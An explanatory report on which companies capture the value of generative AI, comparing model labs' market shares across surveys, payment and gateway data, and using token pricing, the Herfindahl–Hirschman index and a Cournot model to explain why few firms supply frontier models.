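# Who captures the value of generative AI: market share among model providers and the position of cloud and software companies

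## The layers of the AI business and what capturing value means

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. It relies on a model, a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted by training it on huge amounts of data. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies do it. Most businesses that use generative AI buy it from someone else, either as direct access to a model or as a software product with a model inside. The money then spreads across several industries, from chip design to office software. Economists use the term value capture for the part of a technology's gains that a firm keeps as profit. Who captures the value of generative AI is disputed, and a company's share of sales is a weaker guide than one might expect.

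### From chip to customer

Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) sorted the industry into infrastructure, models and applications in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It helps to split infrastructure into chips and cloud computing and to add the customer, who pays for all of it, for a total of five layers.

Nvidia is the main supplier of the specialised chips that models run on. AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Cloud companies put such chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by Oracle and younger specialists such as CoreWeave. Model labs rent that power, or own it in Google's case, to train models and run them for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and xAI, Mistral and Cohere also train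 their own models. Application companies build models into products that people use at work, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the coding tool Cursor and the AI features inside Salesforce. Their customer might be a bank, a hospital or a single programmer.

Few of the big firms operate in only one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells office software that uses them. Microsoft rents out computing power, resells other companies' models and sells applications. It also invested early in OpenAI, which still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots and coding tools as well as access to their models.

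Companies also sell their rivals' models. Amazon offers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through its Bedrock service, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as sellers of that model, so Google earns money from a competitor to Gemini.

In early 2023, Bornstein and colleagues made a rough estimate of how much of the customer's dollar reaches each layer. They estimated that application companies spent 20 to 40 per cent of revenue on running models. If that money went to a lab, the lab passed about half of it on to a cloud company, so 10 to 20 per cent of the industry's revenue ended up with cloud companies. The essay also estimated that infrastructure firms received most of the money in the market, which is hard to reconcile with 10 to 20 per cent unless investors' money is included. Startups that trained their own models were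 spending up to 80 or 90 per cent of their early funding on cloud computing. Much of the infrastructure layer's revenue at that point came from venture capital rather than from customers.

### What one request costs

A developer's program reaches a model through an application programming interface, or API. The program sends a request, the model's answer comes back, and the lab charges by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. OpenAI describes the bill as a sum over three kinds of token: input (what the program sends), cached input (text that the lab has recently processed and stored) and output (what the model writes). With prices per million tokens, the formula is:

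cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a program sends it a contract of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) and gets back a 1,000-token summary, the input costs 8 cents and the output 4 cents, for a total of 12 cents. A second question about the same contract can reuse the stored text at $0.40 per million tokens, which reduces the cost of the contract from 8 cents to 0.4 cents. With a reply of the same length, the second call costs 4.4 cents. Storing the text initially costs a little extra.

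Such charges add up when a model works as an agent for hours, calling tools and rereading its own notes. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5, the company's mid-priced model, that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its cached input costs half as much, at $0.20 per million tokens. Each model's input and output prices are a fifth lower than its predecessor's, which were $10 and $50 per million tokens. Both labs halve the price for work that can wait and double it for faster answers. Large customers may also negotiate discounts, so outsiders can't calculate a lab's revenue by multiplying tokens by list prices.

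The lab that makes a model does not always bill the customer for it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon invoices the customer. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic meters the use at its own rates, and Amazon only adds the charge to the customer's cloud bill.

### Tokens, spending, revenue, profit and market value

People who argue about who is winning in AI often cite different measures as if they were the same. Token share is a provider's share of all the text processed, while spend share is its share of the money paid for models. Because prices vary so much, a provider can lead on one measure and trail on the other. For prompts of ordinary length, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs one eightieth as much as Fable 5.2. If a developer sends 90 per cent of all tokens to Haiku and 10 per cent to Fable, with the same mix of input and output on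 each, Fable accounts for about 90 per cent of the bill. If the two models came from different companies, Fable's maker would have the larger spend share despite processing only a tenth of the tokens.

Revenue is the money a company books from everything it sells, which for a lab includes consumer subscriptions as well as API access. The amount depends partly on accounting choices. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a lab's model and the cloud company keeps $20. The lab can book either $100 of revenue and $20 of cost or $80 of revenue, and its profit is the same. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, notes press reports that AI firms differ on this point, and that there isn't enough public information to correct for it consistently. Labs also often publish a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a company growing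 very fast, the run rate is far from its revenue in any actual year. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and announced a run rate above $47 billion in May 2026.

Profit is what remains of sales after costs, so a company with large sales can still lose money. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 exceeded $8 billion. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) classified 29 sellers of model access in June 2026 and found eight profitable. Most of the eight were arms of large cloud companies, and none was an independent company whose main business was running models. The finding is limited because a cloud company's classification can reflect the profits of its parent or its whole cloud division, and some values are estimates.

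Market value is what investors think a company's future profits are worth today. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, about 35 times its annualised revenue, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month. Anthropic's round in May valued it at $965 billion, at most about 20 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic therefore had roughly twice the annualised revenue that OpenAI had in March, but its valuation was only 13 per cent higher.

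A hypothetical example shows how much revenue and profit can differ. Customers pay an application company $100. That company buys model access from a lab, the lab rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next layer | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $38 | $2 |
| Model lab | $60 | $40 | $15 | $5 |
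| Cloud company | $40 | $20 | $8 | $12 |
| Chip company | $20 | none | $6 | $14 |

The application company has the most revenue and the least profit, and the opposite is true of the chip company. The revenue column adds up to $220, although customers paid only $100, because several companies count the same dollars as revenue. The four profits add up to $33.

Customers capture value too. If the product is worth $150 to the people who paid $100 for it, they are $50 better off, which is more than the combined profit of all four companies. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and no company records it in its accounts. If a rival forces the lab to cut its price for model access from $60 to $50, the lab's $5 profit becomes a $5 loss. If the application company holds its own price, its profit rises from $2 to $12. If competitors make it pass the saving on, customers pay $90 and their gain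 grows to $60. In both cases the product is as useful as before, and only the division of its value changes. A fall in model prices is therefore bad for labs, other things equal, but you can't tell from it alone who benefits.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how far a few firms dominate a market is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

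HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. In an older Department of Justice example, four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent give a score of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. This threshold appears in *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. The authorities first adopted it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The Global Legal Post reports that both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said that the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals, according to Brown (2026), in *US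 FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*.

A market with five firms of equal size scores 2,000, and no market with five or fewer firms can score lower. Any market supplied by so few labs is therefore highly concentrated, however hard they compete. Crossing the threshold is not illegal. The guidelines presume harm only when a merger leaves a market above the threshold and raises the index by more than 100 points, so a lab that grows by winning customers does not trigger the presumption.

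The index also depends on which measure of market share is used, and it doesn't show who holds each share. For the two companies, one with 90% of tokens and the other with 90% of spending, the HHI is about 8,200 on either measure, even though the leader differs. It doesn't measure profit either, so a monopolist that loses money still scores 10,000.

### Two expectations from 2023

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, two opposed views formed about where the profits would go.

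One view was that labs would dominate because they owned the scarce technology. Vipra and Korinek (2023) explained the economics behind it in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Training a model is expensive, but running it for one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as customers are added and the largest producer can undercut the rest. Skilled researchers, data and computing power are also scarce, which keeps newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They also warned that the winners could extend their power into the industries that use the models, which at the extreme might mean the whole economy because the models are so general.

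Anthropic told investors something similar in a fundraising document from spring 2023, which the news site TechCrunch obtained and Slashdot relayed in *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. The company proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available, and to enter more than a dozen industries. It expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

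On the other view, models would become interchangeable, and the profits would go to the companies that owned the infrastructure or had the customers. A senior Google engineer argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a significant barrier to competitors. Vipra and Korinek wrote partly to dispute that memo. Bornstein and colleagues were more tentative. They saw no "systemic moats", meaning lasting protection from competitors, at any layer, because applications relied on similar models, labs trained similar designs on similar data, and clouds ran the same chips. Infrastructure companies looked like the biggest winners so far, while most labs, which had made the market possible, had yet to reach large commercial scale. But developers told them that models had not yet become interchangeable.

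The second view had some historical support. Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, observed that most of the gains from earlier kinds of AI had gone to large established companies such as Google and Meta, though they thought generative AI might break the pattern. Peterson cites the general theory behind the second view, that an inventor can lose the profits to firms with the complementary assets needed to sell the invention, such as factories or a distribution network.

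The argument continues. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a strong case for the second view, treating models as a cheap commodity and placing the value in integration, private data and trust. Its main evidence is that changing cloud companies can mean moving petabytes of data and undoing years of technical work, while changing models can mean little more than sending requests to a new address. On the other side, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, by then an investor in OpenAI, and described an "emerging oligopoly" of labs where others had predicted a more level field.

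The 2023 positions were closer than they look. Vipra and Korinek claimed a tendency to monopoly only for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and expected fierce competition among the rest. Bornstein and colleagues accepted that the leading labs had an advantage in capital, talent and user data, but doubted that it would last. Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead at the frontier lasts and how much of the work customers pay for needs a frontier model.

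## How developers' spending is measured and who leads

No public record shows what developers and companies pay each model lab. Labs that publish revenue usually give one total that includes consumer subscriptions, and cloud companies seldom break out their sales of a particular lab's models. Estimates of market share come from outsiders who survey buyers, study company payments or publish traffic data from a gateway, a service that gives developers many models through one connection. These estimates differ widely. Around the start of 2026, one venture capital firm put OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models at 27 per cent and another put it at about 56 per cent.

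### Menlo Ventures' surveys

The lower figure comes from Menlo Ventures, which has reported on companies' AI spending every year since 2023. Its December 2025 report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), drew on a survey of 495 managers at US companies that already used AI. The managers stated what share of their company's AI work ran on each model. Menlo gave larger applications more weight, compared the results with published accounts where it could, and treated them as an estimate of the dollars each lab received. It estimated the size of the whole market separately, by combining the survey with public information about AI companies' revenue.

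The latest edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), came out on 3 November. The polling company Morning Consult carried out the survey in September and reached nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to the Chinese business reporter 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The four years of results look like this, in per cent of companies' spending on model APIs:

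| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 |
| 2024 | 34 | 24 | – | 42, with Google |
| 2025 | 27 | 40 | 21 | 12 |
| 2026 | 31 | 55 | 9 | 5 |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 comes from that year's edition, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years and then regained a little. Anthropic gained every year. Google tripled its share by 2025 and lost more than half of it the following year.

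The series is less consistent than it looks in the table. In a mid-year update, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32 per cent, OpenAI 25 and Google 20, but those were shares of use, and the survey had only 150 respondents. Anthropic's apparent jump from 32 to 40 per cent in the five months to December therefore reflects a change of measure and a different sample as well as growth.

Even the December figures, though labelled as spending, may be closer to shares of use. Tully and colleagues put open-weight models, which any company may host, at 11 per cent of the market in 2025. The 2026 edition labels the same 11 per cent as the 2025 share of usage, and 岳 reports the matching share of spending as 6 per cent. If the other 2025 shares also reflect usage, part of Anthropic's rise from 40 to 55 per cent could come from the switch to a stricter measure of spending, because a lab with expensive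 models has a larger share of spending than of use.

In 2026, open-weight models had a much larger share of usage than of spending. They had 19 per cent of usage at an average price of $0.13 per million tokens, while closed models had the other 81 per cent at about $0.70. Multiplying usage by price gives open-weight models 4 per cent of spending, the same share Menlo reports.

Menlo has also changed its estimates of the market's size. Tully and colleagues put companies' generative AI spending in 2025 at $37 billion, including $4 billion for infrastructure to train models. The 2026 edition puts it at $33 billion, probably because it covers only "deployment", meaning the use of finished models and applications. Menlo has lowered its total for 2024 twice, from $13.8 billion in the original report to $11.5 billion and then $8.5 billion.

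Menlo estimates $176.8 billion for 2026, 5.4 times as much as the year before. This probably overstates growth, because the two figures are not comparable in a market growing this quickly. 岳 describes the $176.8 billion as an annualised figure for September, whereas Tully and colleagues presented the earlier total as what companies spent in 2025.

Most of the $176.8 billion comes from Menlo's market model. The respondents together controlled a little over $4 billion of AI spending, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网, which is about 2 per cent of the total. They all worked for American companies, but 岳 describes the total as worldwide, which it would have to be given how much the labs earn. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) on SaaStr,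 a website for software businesses. At that rate, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year from customers everywhere, and Menlo's estimate for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together is $122.7 billion.

The $122.7 billion is 69 per cent of company spending on deployed AI, up from 50 per cent in 2025. This market is broader than the one in the table because it includes applications, where many other firms compete. In API spending alone, the three labs' combined share rose from 88 to 95 per cent.

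Menlo's 2025 total excludes chips, the fees that cloud companies charge for running models, and AI features inside existing software. Subscriptions to the labs' own products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, count as application spending, so they fall outside the API shares. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, added up the AI revenue that sellers had disclosed and got $100 billion to $135 billion a year worldwide, about three times Menlo's $37 billion. Much of the gap comes from Menlo's exclusions, Dubach's worldwide coverage, and the use of run rates instead of calendar-year revenue.

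### Why Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI at 56 per cent

Wang and colleagues published their survey for Andreessen Horowitz in January 2026, seven weeks after Menlo's, so timing can't explain the difference. They asked 100 senior executives at companies from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Every company had revenue of at least $500 million, and most had more than 10,000 employees. OpenAI received about 56 per cent of these companies' spending on models. Its models were in production at 78 per cent of the companies and Anthropic's at 44 per cent, whether bought directly or through a cloud company.

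The survey left out startups that make AI coding tools. These firms send huge numbers of tokens to model labs, and Anthropic is strongest in programming. Tully and colleagues put its share of the coding market at 54 per cent, against 21 per cent for OpenAI. Menlo's weighting included startups' applications and gave the largest ones the most influence. Large established companies spend more on general chatbots, internal search and customer support. They adopted these uses early, and Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in them.

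A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that large companies of the kind Andreessen Horowitz surveyed give OpenAI 56 per cent of their spending and that all other buyers give it 10 per cent. The 10 per cent is only an assumption. If w is the large companies' part of total spending, OpenAI's overall share matches Menlo's 27 per cent when

56w + 10(1 − w) = 27

which gives w = 0.37. Both surveys could then be right if the other buyers, mostly startups and technology firms, accounted for 63 per cent of the money.

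Payment data make that believable. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, found that 1 per cent of its customers account for 80 per cent of what all its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports that most of these heavy buyers are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Spending this uneven is hard to capture with a small survey, because a random sample of 100 Ramp customers would contain, on average, only one heavy buyer.

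Other differences between the surveys are harder to quantify. Menlo surveyed only US companies, while Andreessen Horowitz's respondents also worked in Canada, Europe, Asia and Australia. Menlo began with the models behind applications in production, while Andreessen Horowitz asked about spending on models more generally. Andreessen Horowitz's respondents came from a vendor's database and were not a random sample, so Wang and colleagues warn that firms ahead in AI may be over-represented.

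Each firm has also invested in the company that came first in its own survey. Menlo discloses in its reports that it has invested in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, the largest source of gateway data used here. Wang and colleagues disclose that Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, and say they therefore checked their results against outside data and public revenue estimates. These interests justify some suspicion, particularly about whom the firms surveyed and how they weighted the answers. But they are weak evidence that either firm's numbers are wrong, because the difference in who took part pushes the results in the same direction as bias from the investments would.

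One outside check came from the data company Yipit, which runs a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies. About 85 per cent of them used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic, whether through an API or an application. That supports Andreessen Horowitz's finding that more large companies use OpenAI. It doesn't confirm the 56 per cent, because the panel counts a company as a user whether it tried a model once or runs its whole business on it.

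### What company payments show

Ramp uses payment records rather than managers' memories. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's AI index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a company as an adopter in any month when it pays any amount for an AI product. The index therefore includes the labs' own applications, which Menlo's API shares leave out. Ramp's broader spending figures include chatbot and coding subscriptions, API tokens and rented computing power, according to the news site TechInformed (2026).

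Kharazian reports that 44.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, reached 6.3 per cent after gaining 2.2 percentage points in a month. Overall, 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for AI. A business that pays two labs is counted for both, so the labs' percentages are not market shares.

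Anthropic did not overtake OpenAI in business adoption until April 2026. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put OpenAI at 34.8 per cent in November 2025. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put Anthropic at 34.4 per cent and OpenAI at 32.3 per cent in April. Both have gained customers since then, and Anthropic's lead has widened to about four percentage points.

Anthropic's lead in spending is much larger than four points. In the week ending 23 October, it received 60.5 per cent of what Ramp's customers spent on AI tokens, SaaStr reports. In March, it received more than 73 per cent of spending by a narrower group, companies buying AI tools for the first time, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, first-time buyers' spending had been split equally between Anthropic and OpenAI, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60 to 40. Someone using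 Ramp's data could give Anthropic's share of the business market as 45, 60 or 73 per cent, depending on the measure.

Adoption and spending differ so much because the heaviest users spend far more than the median business. In October the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1 per cent of businesses was $10,200 per employee, about 600 times as much.

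Ramp's customers include a larger share of startups and technology-minded companies than American business as a whole, and its data leaves out large corporations that manage their spending with another provider. The data also omits free tools and accounts that employees pay for themselves. It probably undercounts Google's customers in particular, because a company that gets Gemini as part of its Google office subscription makes no separate payment for it.

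Sales through cloud companies are another likely gap, since the record of a payment to Amazon may not show which lab's model the business bought. Dubach estimated that in early 2026 about $7 billion of Anthropic's $19 billion run rate came through Amazon's cloud, and about $11 billion of OpenAI's $25 billion came through Microsoft's.

Figures for recent months are also provisional. Ramp first put July's median spending among its top 1 per cent at about $7,400 per employee. It raised the figure to $8,000 after more transactions came in, according to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and by early November SaaStr was quoting $9,873 for the same month. A fall in the newest figure may disappear once it is revised. Ramp cautions that its numbers for the top 1 per cent are volatile because the group is small.

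### Gateways and agent platforms

Gateways count the tokens and dollars that pass through them, so their figures are quick and exact for the traffic they handle. OpenRouter publishes weekly data, and Vercel AI Gateway also provides data on developers' choices. In the week of 7 September 2026, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024 (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Six weeks later, 60.5 per cent of token spending by Ramp's customers still went to Anthropic.

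OpenRouter's customers are very different from large companies. More than half of its usage comes from outside the United States, and many of its users are individual developers. They use a gateway to choose among models, so they may switch providers more readily than a company with an annual contract. Large companies often negotiate directly with a lab or buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and none of that spending passes through OpenRouter.

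Marshall's article reports a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, that asked companies which platform they mainly use to coordinate their AI agents. Such a platform controls which agent runs when, which tools it may use and what happens if a step fails. A company that builds its agents around one lab's platform has more to rebuild if it leaves. In August 2026, 162 organisations named their main platform. OpenAI's came first with 53, followed by Google's with 39. Anthropic's had 18, or 11 per cent, far below its 55 per cent share of API spending in Menlo's data.

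OpenAI's users were also more committed. Of the 75 organisations that used its platform, 52 made it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic. But Anthropic attracted more interest relative to its size, since 36 organisations were considering its platform for the coming year.

These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Even in a random sample of 162, OpenAI's lead over Google could easily be chance, and Anthropic's 17 out of 45 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. But respondents chose to take part, and most came from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. The leader has changed with nearly every round: Microsoft in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies' preferences probably didn't change that fast, and Marshall notes that the sample changed between rounds.

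A company's agent platform is also weak evidence of where its model spending goes. Google sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, so a company might use Google's software to coordinate its agents and pay for Claude to do the work. VentureBeat's result therefore doesn't contradict Menlo's, but it raises the possibility that Anthropic has a weaker position among ordinary mid-sized companies than its revenue suggests.

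### Has the market become more concentrated?

Menlo's shares give a value for the HHI, the index of concentration. For the three largest labs alone:

2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

The other companies hardly affect the index. Together they had 12 per cent of spending in 2025, which would add 144 points if a single firm had all of it, and in 2026 they could add no more than 25. The index therefore rose by well over 1,000 points in a year, from a level already above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration.

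Anthropic's growth accounts for the increase. Its squared share rose by 1,425 points and OpenAI's by 232, while Google's fell by 360. If the 2025 shares measure use, as the open-weight figures suggest, some of the rise in Menlo's data is a measurement artefact. To explain all of it, the error would have to be large enough to hide that Anthropic and OpenAI were already almost as dominant in 2025 as they were a year later.

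The index depends only on the sizes of companies' shares, so it can rise even when the leader loses first place. OpenAI's 50 per cent contributed 2,500 points in 2023, and Anthropic's 55 per cent contributed 3,025 in 2026. Concentration was probably lower for a time between those dates, when the lead changed hands and no company had half the market. The three labs' shares in 2023 give 2,693 points, and the remaining 31 per cent could have added up to 961 if one firm had held it all. The total for 2023 was therefore at most 3,654, which is still below the figure for 2026.

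Du (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of token prices. Du found that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent. Du argued from this that competition was correcting the market and that regulators had less reason to hurry.

Du's market shares don't measure spending, however. The study uses list prices for 318 models, training records for 3,237 models and 62 dated price changes. Du acknowledges having no data on transaction volumes and estimating market share from proxies, but doesn't say which ones.

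DeepSeek's 13 per cent is far above its share of American companies' spending. In Menlo's 2026 data, open-weight models receive 4 per cent of that spending, and DeepSeek receives 15 per cent of the open-weight portion, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The 13 per cent might be realistic as a share of tokens worldwide or of consumer use. Use can spread across more companies while spending concentrates in fewer, as in Menlo's figures for open-weight models, whose share of usage is rising while their share of spending is falling.

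Du's label of "moderately concentrated" for the 2,086 result is also out of date, because it was correct only under the older threshold of 2,500.

Andreessen Horowitz's survey has a different leader, OpenAI. The executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent of their spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Those shares produce an HHI of at least 3,457. A buyer or regulator worried about dependence on a few labs would reach a similar view from either survey, but an investor choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a different conclusion from each.

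### What the measurements agree on

Anthropic gained a lot of ground on OpenAI between 2025 and the middle of 2026, according to Menlo, Andreessen Horowitz, Ramp and Enterprise Technology Research, a firm that surveys technology buyers. In its survey of about 500 respondents, the share of companies using Anthropic and planning to continue rose from 21 to 48 per cent in the year to March 2026. OpenAI was still ahead at 56 per cent, but its lead had shrunk from 41 points to 8 (SaaStr, *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*, 2026).

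OpenAI has been doing better since the summer. In September, OpenRouter's users spent more on its models than on any other provider's. In October, Ramp's customers increased their token spending with OpenAI by 2.1 per cent and with Anthropic by 0.5 per cent. These are small movements over a short period, and Anthropic remains well ahead in Ramp's spending data.

The sources disagree, however, about Google. Menlo reported that it lost more than half its share of API spending in a year, Wang and colleagues found it gaining, and VentureBeat's respondents put its agent platform second. Some of the difference may arise because companies get Gemini in many ways, including through office software and Google's cloud.

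Every data set that measures companies' spending directly shows it concentrated among a few providers. Menlo puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of API spending at 86 per cent. OpenAI alone had more than half of spending in Andreessen Horowitz's survey, as did Anthropic among Ramp's customers.

The sources also agree that Anthropic is strongest in programming. Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz both found it ahead there, and Enterprise Technology Research attributes much of its growth to coding assistants. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, down from early summer. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian expects such work to go to cheaper and faster models, so the ranking of the labs could change as companies use AI for more than code.

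## Why few companies can supply frontier models

The leading lab has changed since 2023, but the group competing for the lead has stayed small. The usual explanation is the cost structure that Vipra and Korinek described in 2023, in which training a model is expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. A lab also has to pay for training before it has sold anything.

### What training costs

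Training has two expensive stages. In pretraining, the lab adjusts the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the lab gives the model tasks such as programming and rewards good results.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* collects cost estimates for four OpenAI models: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The estimates rose more than ten-thousandfold in six years. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected single training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

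Estimates of training costs usually cover only the computing power for the final run, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Competing costs more because companies must also pay for abandoned runs, experiments, data and salaries. The figure of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, probably has the same limitation. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* treats that figure as proof that the American labs never needed to spend so much.

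Menlo Ventures, using a broader measure, estimates that every dollar spent developing models in 2026 is generating $1.70 of revenue from deployed AI. Dividing its $176.8 billion market by 1.7 gives about $104 billion of development spending. The ratio makes the labs' position look better than it is, because other companies receive part of the $1.70. The three largest labs get 69 per cent of deployment spending, or about $1.17, and they still have to pay for running their models. Including consumer subscriptions, which Menlo leaves out, would raise the labs' revenue. But the $176.8 billion is annualised, so if the development figure covers the calendar year, the ratio compares a late, high level of sales with a whole year's costs.

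However, running a model is expensive relative to what customers pay. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI's 2024 price of $10 per million output tokens was close to the cost of running the model. Traditional software costs almost nothing to copy, so at the same level of sales, a lab gains less from its size than a traditional software company does.

### How many labs a market can hold

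A simple economic model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI models whatever the price, which economists call unit-elastic demand. Each of n identical firms pays a fixed cost F and then decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given. This is Cournot competition, and it suits this business because labs book computing power long before they sell it.

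If the firms together supply a quantity Q, the price P is S/Q. A firm that supplies q at a running cost of c per unit expands until one more unit would add only c to its revenue:

P × (1 − q/Q) = c

With n equal firms, q/Q is 1/n. The gap between price and running cost is therefore 1/n of the price. Each firm has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it:

earnings before fixed cost = S/n × 1/n = S/n²

Firms can survive as long as S/n² is at least F, so the market holds about √(S/F) of them, rounded down. Take S as $180 billion a year, roughly Menlo's estimate, and F as $20 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration:

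| Firms | Revenue of each | Earnings before fixed cost | Profit after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $90 billion | $45 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| 4 | $45 billion | $11.25 billion | −$8.75 billion |

Three firms survive. A fourth would take customers from the others and push down the price, and all four would lose money. The number of firms falls as the fixed cost F rises, but less than proportionally. The market would hold six firms at a fixed cost of $5 billion and two at $45 billion. The result also depends on what counts as the market. Menlo's total includes money that goes to application and cloud companies. If the market size S includes only the $122.7 billion that the three largest labs receive, the market would hold two firms at a fixed cost of $20 billion.

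Fiercer price competition would leave room for even fewer companies. If two labs sold identical models and competed only on price, each would undercut the other until the price fell to running cost. Neither would then recover its fixed costs, so only one could last. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this case, with prices that barely covered running costs. Several labs carried on because investors covered the shortfall in the hope of later profits. Labs can escape such a price war if their models differ enough for some customers to pay extra for the one they prefer.

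### When a bigger market doesn't mean more firms

In the simple model, a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. This assumes the fixed cost, F, stays the same as demand grows. That is a strange assumption for AI, because labs choose how much to spend on training and spend more when the market is larger.

When firms can attract customers by spending more on quality or advertising, a larger market makes a lead more valuable, so the leading firms spend more and the others must match them or fall behind. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) argues that concentration in such industries therefore stays above some minimum, however large the market becomes. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries with little advertising, such as salt, could be less concentrated in larger markets, but a few firms kept a large share of heavily advertised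 industries, such as breakfast cereals, even in big countries.

If the labs always increase F to one-ninth of S, then √(S/F) is 3 whether customers spend $180 billion or $1.8 trillion.

The argument holds only if the extra money wins customers across much of the market, a condition Sutton developed in later work on research spending. If a better model for lawyers did nothing for programmers, specialists could divide the market, and an expensive general lead would not be profitable. So the argument depends heavily on how general the models are.

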